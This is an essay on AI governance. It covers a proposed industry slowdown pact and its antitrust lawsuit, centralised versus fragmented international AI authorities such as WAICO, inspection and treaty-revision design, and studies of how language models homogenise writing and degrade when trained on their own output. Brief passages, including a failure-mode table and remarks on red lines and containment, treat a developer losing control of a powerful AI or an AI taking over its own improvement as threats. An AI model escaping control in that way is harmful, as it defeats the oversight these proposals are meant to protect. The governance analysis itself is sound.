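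In the race model, a binding limit would remove the reward for cutting corners without removing any of the teams. The form of the limit would matter a good deal for diversity. Suppose one company's AI scores 100 on some scale and another's scores 80. If no company may improve by more than 10 per cent a year, the second will never catch up while the first improves at the full rate, but it could close the gap if the rule were instead that no company may exceed 110 this year. A company with an unusual design is likely to start behind, so it would do much better under a ceiling than under a limit on its rate of improvement.

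Shared tests also carry a risk. If all the companies rely on the same evaluators, one team's mistake could let the same dangerous flaw through at every company.

### The dispute over antitrust law

The second step of Amodei's plan may be illegal in the United States, where section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival about a security flaw is unlikely to break this law, but agreeing to improve products more slowly is much riskier. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

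On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement. Stan notes that the complaint cites no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' public replies as acceptance, and his remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

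The plaintiffs will have to show that public support for an idea amounted to an agreement, and that the agreement harmed customers. That may be difficult because the leading laboratories were still overtaking one another within weeks. But if there was an agreement, good intentions may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price and argued that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

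An older case shows how cooperation for the public good can go wrong. In 1969 the American government sued the country's largest carmakers over a joint programme on pollution controls that began in the 1950s. It accused them of using the programme to avoid competing to develop and install the equipment. The companies settled without admitting this. If AI companies shared all their safety research and agreed that none would move ahead of the others, they might likewise end up with less safety.

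Lawyers disagree about whether the law needs to change. Before Amodei's essay appeared, Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) had supported a bill to reassure companies that they could legally work together on security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already leaves more room for coordination than the argument about a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down as ordinary safety cooperation or as something needing special protection.

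Critics also doubted the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned why companies would ask for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration had called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A limit on each company's rate of improvement would act as a moat by keeping newcomers out.

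The suspicion is reasonable, but a leader can benefit from a rule that is also good for everyone else. A better test is who writes the rule and who can change it. If Congress ordered every company to slow down, the companies would not need to agree among themselves, newcomers could at least lobby against terms that shut them out, and voters could replace the people responsible. Amodei moved in this direction in November, when his second essay outlined legislation including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The White House had meanwhile chosen self-regulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

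### Which failures favour fewer developers

The best number of developers depends on the failure, and for some failures the number hardly matters:

| Failure | What reduces the risk | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier goes bankrupt or has an outage | More developers | They all rent the same data centre |
| Somebody steals a dangerous model | Fewer developers | One large project attracts better thieves |
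| A developer loses control of a powerful AI | Fewer developers | Others can contain it, or merging starts a race between blocs |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | More developers | They all answer to the same government |
| Every model makes the same mistake | Developers that differ more | Nobody notices which model is right |
| A developer publishes a model that helps make weapons | Joint decisions about release | One developer ignores the decision |

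Some of these choices are harder over long periods because the risks on both sides accumulate. The dangerous model in the earlier example had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. If five developers each carried this risk, the chance over a century would be about 39 per cent. Somebody who cares about distant generations therefore has more reason than most people to want few developers of the most dangerous systems. They also have more reason to fear a single project, because each new set of leaders might abuse it.

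Safety and diversity conflict less if governments limit dangerous capabilities rather than the number of AI companies. A small company whose model only reads X-rays can provide a backup for a hospital without giving anyone a new way to start a pandemic. Useful and dangerous capabilities are harder to separate in general-purpose models, because much of the knowledge that makes them useful to a vaccine researcher also makes them dangerous.

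## One international authority for AI or many

A limit on dangerous AI works only if somebody can enforce it on every developer able to exceed it. National laws mostly apply only within a country's borders, but a model released in one country can do harm in every other. Governments could give the job of setting and enforcing limits to one international authority, divide it among many, or choose an arrangement in between.

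*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) treats centralisation as a matter of degree. Governance of an issue is more centralised when a single global institution handles more of its coordination, oversight and regulation. Trade is near the centralised end, because the World Trade Organization is responsible for most global trade rules. Environmental policy, where rules are spread across hundreds of treaties, is near the other end. Civil aviation is in between, since one UN agency sets minimum standards but each country licenses its own pilots.

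Governance of an issue is fragmented when several organisations deal with it and differ in scope, membership and often rules. If their remits overlap and none ranks above the others, political scientists call them a regime complex. The term "polycentric governance" can describe the same bodies, because it also means rule by several partly independent authorities with overlapping remits. People who use it usually mean that the authorities take account of one another. Ten regulators who ignored each other would be fragmented but not polycentric in this sense. They would become polycentric if they read each other's accident reports and changed their rules in response.

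### Cows, police and climate

Much of the evidence for polycentric governance comes from the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. In the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small police forces into large ones, Ostrom and her colleagues compared the two and found that the best size depended on the job. Small and medium-sized forces generally did better at patrolling and answering calls, while large ones did better at work such as running crime laboratories.

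Ostrom then studied commons, which are resources such as pastures and fisheries that many people share and can ruin by overuse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed their own commons for centuries, although many economists thought that only a government or a private owner could protect such resources. In 1517, villagers at Törbel in the Swiss Alps wrote down a rule that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and anyone could check compliance by counting cows.

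In the arrangements that lasted, it was clear who could use the resource, and the users could change the rules. The users, or people answerable to them, kept watch, and penalties for a first offence were small. Outside governments let the users organise themselves. Larger systems, such as irrigation networks, had small groups nested inside bigger ones.

In 2010 Ostrom applied these ideas to climate change, arguing that cities and regions shouldn't wait for a global treaty. They could cut emissions straight away, gain local benefits such as cleaner air, and learn from one another's attempts. She accepted drawbacks, such as the risk that polluters could move to places with weaker rules.

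AI meets some of Ostrom's conditions better than one might expect, because there are only a few frontier developers and their staff know one another, much as villagers do. But the villagers of Törbel suffered themselves if they ruined the pasture, whereas most of the people an AI company might harm have no part in its decisions. Villagers could also count one another's cows, while a company can train a model out of sight. Finally, small penalties for a first offence make sense only if everyone survives it, which may not be the case with AI.

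Her argument therefore suits AI in schools, courts and hospitals, where most failures are local and people soon notice them, but it is much weaker for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic.

### Lessons from older treaties

A central body can have more power than many small ones. WTO members must follow common rules, such as treating one another's goods equally. Cihon and colleagues note that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking those rules. The UN Environment Programme has no similar authority over environmental treaties, even when they conflict. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace the gases that damage it with hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost 30 years to amend the protocol to phase them down.

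The WTO example only partly supports centralisation. Trade officials gained influence partly at the expense of environmental officials. An AI authority whose main purpose was to spread the technology might similarly discourage safety rules.

Centralisation also saves effort. Lawyers speak of "treaty congestion" when there are so many agreements that governments struggle to attend the meetings and write the reports. If a hundred AI bodies each met for a week twice a year, a government would need more than four full-time officials just to attend. Rich countries can afford the staff, but poor ones often can't. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while at least a hundred countries were party to none.

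The main drawback of a central body is that it takes a long time to create and is then hard to change. It took 19 countries eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, took 91 months to produce a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. The later talks took longer partly because they involved more countries, but they also covered services, farming and patents. AI changes a great deal in 91 months. If talks of that length had begun when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, they would have ended in September 2026.

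A central body may work well until circumstances change and then fail badly. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s, and critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of giving companies too much influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. At the WTO, a single member, the United States, disabled a central part of the system by refusing to approve new judges for the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

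Cihon and colleagues point out that a regime complex would fail completely only if all its institutions failed at once. This is the insurance argument from ecology, and it has the same weakness, because the institutions may fail together. Chesterman stresses that a few private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, and when to release it. If a hundred institutions all rely on those companies for information, they could all miss the same danger. Lobbyists may find one institution easier to capture than a hundred, but the richest companies are the ones that can afford to send someone to every institution's meetings.

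Any treaty has to trade breadth (how many countries join) against depth (how much they must do). Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change wanted the United States to join without a Senate vote, which they expected to lose, so they let countries set their own targets and made few duties legally binding. Other countries accepted these weaker rules to include the United States, which has since left the agreement twice. For military AI, Cihon and colleagues discuss splitting a large treaty into smaller ones, on testing or liability for example, so that a powerful country might accept at least some of them.

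When there are several institutions, governments can take an issue to whichever one suits them, a practice called forum shopping. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property away from a UN body where developing countries had more influence, first to a specialist agency and then to the WTO. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums when talks stalled, and the new forum produced the treaty that bans landmines. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. After the United States blocked it at the G7, the negotiations moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries.

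Institutions can also learn to coordinate without anyone in charge. The WTO grew out of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many smaller trade treaties, though this took nearly half a century.

Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body with a manageable remit could be better than fragmentation, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They repeat the warning in *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), which applies the same trade-offs to machines that could outperform people at every task. A bad institution does more harm than none because it gets in the way of a better one. Governments can say they have already dealt with the problem, members who benefit from the rules can block reform, and a public failure can make people less willing to try again.

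The value of founding a central authority today depends heavily on whether people can replace it later. Suppose, as an invented example, that a good authority is worth 10 units a year, a bad one 2, and the existing patchwork 4. An authority founded today has a 30 per cent chance of being good, and one founded in ten years, with more experience, has a 60 per cent chance. If nobody can ever replace it, founding it today is worth 440 units on average over a century, while waiting is worth 652. But if people can replace a bad authority after ten years, with the same 60 per cent chance of success, founding it today is worth 742, which is more than waiting ten years for a permanent one.

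### The institutions of 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI, neither of which can make binding rules. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss AI and every country can take part. The panel reported in July 2026, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva that month.

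European institutions have more legal force but fewer members. The EU AI Act is a binding law with fines for companies that break it. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is larger than the EU and separate from it, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature. Countries outside Europe can join, and the Council of the EU's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied a proposal for the EU to join too. The treaty gives members considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies and does not require them to apply it to national security.

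Several governments have also created AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks, and linked them in an international network in 2024. But priorities can change quickly. Chesterman recounts that within two years of the 2023 summit that launched the British and American institutes, both had new names and the summit series had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title.

China's premier proposed the newest institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) gives the same number of countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*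 (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table.

The fullest list of members is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese technical standards. It names 37 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Serbia, and describes a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. By November there were 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Signing is only a first step, and China became the first country to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, in a vote reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Its foreign ministry still described the organisation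 as in preparation.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI institutions and agreements in June 2026, a month before the signing. They recorded who could join each one and scored its machinery out of 5, adding a point if it had a budget, another for a secretariat, and others for a published charter, rules for voting and a clear list of members. They also scored how strongly its founding texts emphasised various principles (0, 0.5 or 1 for each) and combined five of these scores:

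Orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Institution or agreement | Who can join | Orientation | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any country | +2.0 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Countries in the region | +1.5 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any country | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Any country | 0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Countries with shared values | −1.0 | 4 |
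| Network of safety institutes | Countries with shared values | −1.0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe treaty | Countries with shared values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Countries in the region | −2.0 | 5 |

None of the eight Western and like-minded entries made it a central aim to narrow the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, but six of the other seven did. WAICO was the only organisation that combined open membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development, though a Chinese declaration from 2023 had set out the same combination.

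The scoring formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, not 0. UNESCO's +1 may be more balanced than it looks. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they had not yet checked whether independent readers would give the same scores. WAICO's single point for machinery is out of date, because it now has a charter, a list of members and at least a plan for a secretariat.

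Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract developing countries, impose no political test, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the Canadian and French proposal. SESEC's list fits all three predictions. Of the 37 countries on it, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia appear to belong to both organizations.

The fifteen cases are a small share of the more than one hundred institutions in a 2025 inventory by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, which Guey and colleagues describe. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe, and only weak differences in what the institutions do. A hundred institutions with similar jobs may add less diversity than their number suggests, much as five near-identical models do in a market.

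### Experiment or rivalry

Supporters of polycentric governance would like each of these institutions to experiment with its own approach and copy what works elsewhere. Guey and colleagues see WAICO more as what political scientists call competitive regime creation, in which countries unhappy with existing institutions build a new one to challenge them. An analyst quoted in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, published by CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, also sees a contest for influence and calls Serbia's membership a warning to Europe. Another contributor doubts that WAICO is best understood as a norm-setting body. Guey and colleagues think WAICO will most likely become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a common position before they negotiate elsewhere.

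Rivals can still learn from each other. If WAICO offers its members training and computing power, Western governments may start to offer more too, and developing countries could gain from both. But SESEC asks whether WAICO's open membership will bring real pluralism or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. If they adopt Chinese standards, adding an institution could reduce the variety of AI rules.

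Cihon and colleagues would distinguish experimentation from rivalry by monitoring whether institutions contradict one another, take steps to work together, and fill gaps that nobody covers. They suggest surveying officials and using software to compare documents. This would reveal conflict and cooperation, but it could miss the difference between copying and learning, since a borrowed rule looks the same in documents whether an institution adopted it because it worked or because a powerful member wanted it.

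Better evidence would be an institution dropping one of its rules after another institution's rule worked better. That requires institutions to record their failures in comparable ways and publish them, even the embarrassing ones. Countries that belong to more than one group could help, because their officials could see how different sets of rules work in the same country. Georgia, for instance, signed the Council of Europe treaty in 2024 and has joined WAICO, and Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes.

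Comparing countries' AI rules can show which work better, but this takes much longer when the harms are rare. If AI caused 200 medical errors a year under one country's rules and 100 under another's, in hospital systems of the same size, the difference would be too large to blame on chance within about six weeks. If the rules were meant to prevent serious accidents that happened twice a year in one country and once in the other, the same comparison would take about 12 years. By then both countries would probably be regulating different technology. The method can't be used for a single global catastrophe, because it would affect every country.

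### Where one gap defeats the rest

The case for a central authority is strongest for those catastrophes. Suppose ten countries each have a regulator enforcing a ban on training a certain kind of dangerous model. Nine of the regulators would catch 95 per cent of violations and the tenth only 20 per cent. The average is 87.5 per cent, but a developer who wants to break the ban will move to the tenth country and face only a 20 per cent chance of being caught. A single authority that caught 80 per cent of violations everywhere would be less effective than nine of the ten regulators, but far more effective than the ten together.

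Such an authority could check what others were building without having to build AI itself, unlike a single international project. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material. Countries declare what they have, and its inspectors visit to check that the declarations are true. For AI, inspectors might check how a data centre uses its chips. Chesterman thinks global AI governance most lacks red lines, particularly for AI that people could neither control nor contain. Red lines would do little good without a way to detect who had crossed them.

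The IAEA's record also shows a risk of relying on a single inspector. Before 1991 it mostly inspected the sites that countries declared, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Because it followed the same procedure everywhere, other countries could have exploited the same gap. Governments later agreed on stronger inspection rules, but each country had to accept them separately.

Having more than one inspector can help if they all check the same places. If three inspectorates each have a 60 per cent chance of finding a violation, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will find it 94 per cent of the time. The earlier group of ten failed because its members divided up the territory, leaving one weak regulator alone in charge of part of it. Nuclear inspection already has some overlap. The European Atomic Energy Community inspects sites in the EU, and Argentina and Brazil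 have a joint agency that inspects theirs, but the IAEA checks those countries too. Several inspectors can therefore check compliance with one set of limits, provided no place relies on the weakest of them alone.

An agreement among a small group of countries might be enough at first. Cihon and colleagues note that the supply of computing power is highly concentrated. If the countries that make or own most advanced chips joined, the agreement could cover nearly everyone capable of training a frontier model. It would cover less as training methods improved. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a model that took 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. A later generation would then need either a much wider agreement or a different kind of limit.

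Governments might not agree to any of this. When they discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, Chesterman writes, they did not want to create an ambitious new institution or pay for one. He thinks major changes in global institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. If he is right, governments may create an AI authority in a hurry after a disaster, when they are least likely to design it well.

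### Letting successors change the rules

An authority designed in a hurry needs some way for later generations to revise it, but the usual ways all weaken it to some extent while it operates.

A sunset clause ends an institution or rule on a fixed date unless its members renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years. In 1995 its members had to choose whether to extend it for a fixed time or indefinitely, and they made it permanent. Countries without nuclear weapons used the occasion to get a stronger review process and a promise to complete a ban on nuclear tests. But they also gave up a deadline that their successors could have used in the same way.

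Sunset clauses can also end good institutions by accident. If an authority must win renewal every ten years and has an 80 per cent chance each time, it has only about a one in three chance of surviving five renewals. Developers may prepare to break a limit they expect to lapse in two years, and experienced inspectors may leave for more secure jobs.

The voting rule matters as much as the date. If renewing the authority needs the agreement of all 38 members, and each agrees 99 per cent of the time, it is renewed 68 per cent of the time. With 193 members, about as many as the UN has, it is renewed 14 per cent of the time. A permanent authority that needs unanimity for any reform has the opposite problem, because one member can block any change. Renewal by a two-thirds majority would better protect successors from both problems.

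Periodic renegotiation keeps the institution going but makes its members reconsider it. Cihon and colleagues list it among several ways to prepare institutions for new technology. The EU AI Act, for example, requires the European Commission to review the law every four years from 2029. But an obligation to reconsider is easy to evade. The UN's founders arranged for the General Assembly to consider, after ten years, whether to hold a conference to review the UN Charter. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold one at a suitable time, but it has never done so.

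Renegotiation can reopen bargains that were working. A country that accepted inspections in exchange for access to chips may ask for more chips, and the others may then want fewer inspections. Frequent renegotiation also makes it harder for anyone to plan around the terms.

An international authority may be unable to stop a powerful member from leaving or make it pay its dues when it does. The WHO's founders left out a withdrawal clause in 1946 because they believed that controlling disease required a universal organisation, an official explains in Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*. The United States joined on condition that it could leave after giving a year's notice and paying its dues. Devex's *Can the US formally withdraw from WHO without paying its debts?* reports that the other members accepted this in 1948. The United States has now given notice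 and considers itself out, but it has not paid.

The possibility that members will leave can push an institution to reform, and countries that leave can try something else. United Nations University (2026) gives the example of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which left a West African organisation and formed their own alliance. It also notes that departures can reduce an institution's funding and move cooperation elsewhere. Another limitation for later generations is that the right to leave belongs to governments, so people cannot leave a bad institution by themselves if their rulers like it.

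Withdrawal from a treaty is most dangerous when a single country outside it can defeat its purpose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Notice helps the other members only if it is longer than the time a departing country needs to build what the treaty forbids. A country that already has the chips and engineers might train a dangerous model within a few months, so an AI treaty would need a longer notice period or a rule that inspections continue after a country leaves.

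If several institutions have separate mandates, later generations can replace one without losing the others. A scientific panel could assess the dangers of AI, a second body could set limits and a third could inspect. If the second came under the control of a few companies, the panel could still publish evidence against it, and governments could reform it while inspections continued. But each body may leave problems to the others or protect its own authority. Governments also lose the chance to negotiate one large agreement in which each makes concessions.

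Dividing the work also lets governments revise each part differently. Inspectors need permanent jobs and authority that doesn't lapse, because somebody could train a forbidden model in a gap of even a few months. The definition of a forbidden model will go out of date much sooner than the inspectors' powers. The EU AI Act already works a little like this. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carry special risks, and the Commission can change that number without amending the whole law. A world authority could go further and make its thresholds expire every three years unless a two-thirds majority renewed them. If the vote was late, the old threshold would stay in force for a few months.

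## How widely shared models narrow language, culture and ideas

Later generations can replace a rule only if somebody thinks of a better one, and people increasingly think and write with AI. More than a billion people use language models, and a few companies supply most of these models. The models learned from human writing, but people now publish text written with a model's help, and developers use some of it to train the next model. If something unusual is lost in each cycle, the range of what people write could shrink without anyone intending it.

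This suspected loop involves three separate claims:

1. A model's output is less varied than the text it learned from.
2. People who write with a model's help produce work that is more alike.
3. The loss builds up from one generation of models to the next.

Evidence that a model makes bland suggestions doesn't show that its users' writing is becoming more alike, since they might rewrite the suggestions in their own way. Nor would evidence that their writing has become more alike show that it will keep doing so, since the change might happen once and then stop.

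### What models leave out

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, introduced the term "generative monoculture" for model output that is less varied than the human text the model was trained on. To test for it, they chose an attribute, such as how positive a text is, and checked whether it varied less in a model's responses than in people's responses to the same task.

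They took 742 books with ten reviews each from the website Goodreads, and had several models write up to ten reviews of each book. A program marked every review as positive or negative. People rarely agreed about a book, but the models nearly always praised it:

| Who wrote the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, before any extra training | 5.9% |
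| Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 trained on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama 2's chat version, also trained on people's ratings | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Users sometimes want this narrowing. On 100 easy problems from a programming contest site, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote correct code more than twice as often as people did, and their programs ran faster. The models also used fewer kinds of algorithm. Having fewer slow and faulty programs is a benefit, but similar programs may share a security flaw.

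Simple ways of making a model's writing more varied helped only a little. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama 2's chat version to write book reviews as a particular person, the share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82 to 58 per cent. Making its choice of words more random also added variety, but at the most random setting no more than about half of its reviews were well-formed text.

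Those models are now old, but Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, found a similar pattern in newer ones and looked at which ideas become less common. They asked eight families of open-weight models for the best solution to climate change, wording the question 64 ways and collecting 50 answers to each version. They compared each family before and after post-training, the extra training that makes a model follow requests and give answers people like. In the larger post-trained models, the odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher. At those odds, a model that originally mentioned it in 10 per cent of answers would mention it in 83 per cent after post-training. Nuclear energy, political change and alternative economic systems all became rarer.

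A model asked for the best solution has some reason to give the same answer every time. This does harm only when millions of people ask and none of them hears of anything else. Peter and colleagues see a bias towards technical fixes, but in their second test, on poverty and homelessness, post-training made models much more likely to suggest a universal basic income, which is hardly a technical fix. It also made them less likely to suggest reforming how landlords behave. The models may simply favour answers that are already familiar.

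Asking a model to brainstorm first brought back some of the missing ideas, and a model specialised in climate questions kept more of them. So one model can give varied answers if someone knows to ask for them.

It is also unclear how much of the narrowing comes from post-training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained a Llama model that had not been post-trained on 980 examples, 30 of which were metaphors about subjects unrelated to time. When they asked it for metaphors about time, it already favoured the river, which dominates other models' answers. They added an example comparing time to a sandwich, but the model did not adopt the comparison and still chose a river in 48 per cent of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the example to change this pattern. Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly reveals and strengthens preferences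 that a model already has. That fits the book reviews, where Llama 2 was slightly too positive to begin with and became far more so. The experiment also suggests that developers could not restore much variety by adding a few unusual examples to post-training.

### What people write with a model's help

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether a narrow model makes its users' writing less varied. The study had 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Each wrote four short texts in English, three on a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o that they could accept by pressing a key.

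| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a program could tell the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the emails alone | 82.9% | 60% |

The figure for emails is striking because always guessing the larger group would have been right 55 per cent of the time. AI brought Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unaided writing, but brought Americans' writing only 0.12 standard deviations closer to Indians' unaided writing.

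GPT-4o's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while a participant who had AI suggestions wrote of sweets, gifts and "a time filled with happiness and warmth". But Indians also finished 35 per cent faster with AI, and Americans 30 per cent faster.

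The rise in similarity is less certain than the statistics suggest, because Agarwal and colleagues treated 6,960 comparisons between texts as independent although they came from only 118 people. But a later experiment supports their finding. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) found that AI drafts changed how both Japanese and American participants wrote, most of all when the draft's style did not match the user's culture.

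AI can change what people argue as well as how they word it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use AI. Heavy AI use was associated with a rise of nearly 70 per cent in essays that took no side. However, the heavy users chose to rely on AI, and may have cared less about the question to begin with.

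Their other test avoids this problem. They took 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each, and had three models revise the essays. The students' own revisions had been small and varied, while the models made large changes that all went in the same direction. The models altered the meaning even when they were told only to correct the grammar.

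There is good evidence that not everyone's thinking is converging. Burtch's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. Many such programs need an arbitrary starting number, and programmers have long liked 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set one, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out in 2022 to 92 per cent in May 2026. The code also became more alike in its variable names and routine steps, but the contestants' approaches to the problems stayed as varied as before. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a similar result from 880,000 texts, which became more uniform in style while keeping their content.

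Burtch suggests that people tell the AI about the choices they care about and leave the rest to it, so only those other choices converge. This is reassuring for Kaggle, where contestants win by finding something their rivals missed, but less so for office emails or school essays, where people may not care much about any of the choices. As AI takes on longer tasks, people will probably leave more of the choices to it.

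### Models that learn from earlier models

Model collapse is the decline in quality of models trained on the output of earlier models. Some researchers also speak of knowledge collapse, a gradual narrowing of the information people can find.

When models learn from other models' output, rare things are the most easily lost. Suppose that one text in a hundred mentions a local custom, and that a model writes a hundred new texts, each with a 1 per cent chance of mentioning it. There is about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them will. If none does, a model trained only on those texts will have no information about the custom. After ten such rounds, the chance that the custom has disappeared is about 84 per cent, even if no model is biased against it.

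Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested whether it helps to have more than one model. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, they took about 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia text and divided them at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each round had three steps:

1. Every model trained on its share of the text.
2. It then read passages of 128 tokens and wrote a continuation of the same length for each.
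3. The researchers pooled and shuffled all the continuations and divided them equally among the models as training text for the next round.

After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured the models' perplexity on human-written text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 30 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens.

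The single model started best because it had all the text. It had the highest average score over the first three rounds with OPT-125M and the first two with GPT-2, but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models had the best average. The group of sixteen started badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved over time. In a 20-round extension of the OPT experiment, the best number of models kept rising.

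An average over ten rounds gives the first round as much weight as the last. People who inherit only the tenth round's models would not care how good the earlier ones were, so the best number for them could be higher than four.

Hodel and West offer two explanations. First, a model learns little from its own output, but a model trained on different data may learn something from it. Second, once the recycled text is bad enough to do harm, a model that trains on less of it is harmed less. This second effect comes from training on less text, not from diversity, although follow-up tests suggest that the amount of text does not explain the whole difference.

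The pattern was stronger with larger models. With 350 million parameters (weights) instead of 125 million, a single model collapsed faster, and sixteen became the best number of models over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the recycled text with human text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the gaps between the groups, but the best number of models still rose with the number of rounds.

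All these models are tiny compared with today's largest, which may have trillions of parameters. In the main experiments, the models differed only because each was trained on a different random part of the same text, so none specialised in a language, a profession or a point of view. Outside the experiments, developers filter their training data, and people choose which of a model's answers to publish. The experiment also does not show how many companies there should be, because one company could train all sixteen models.

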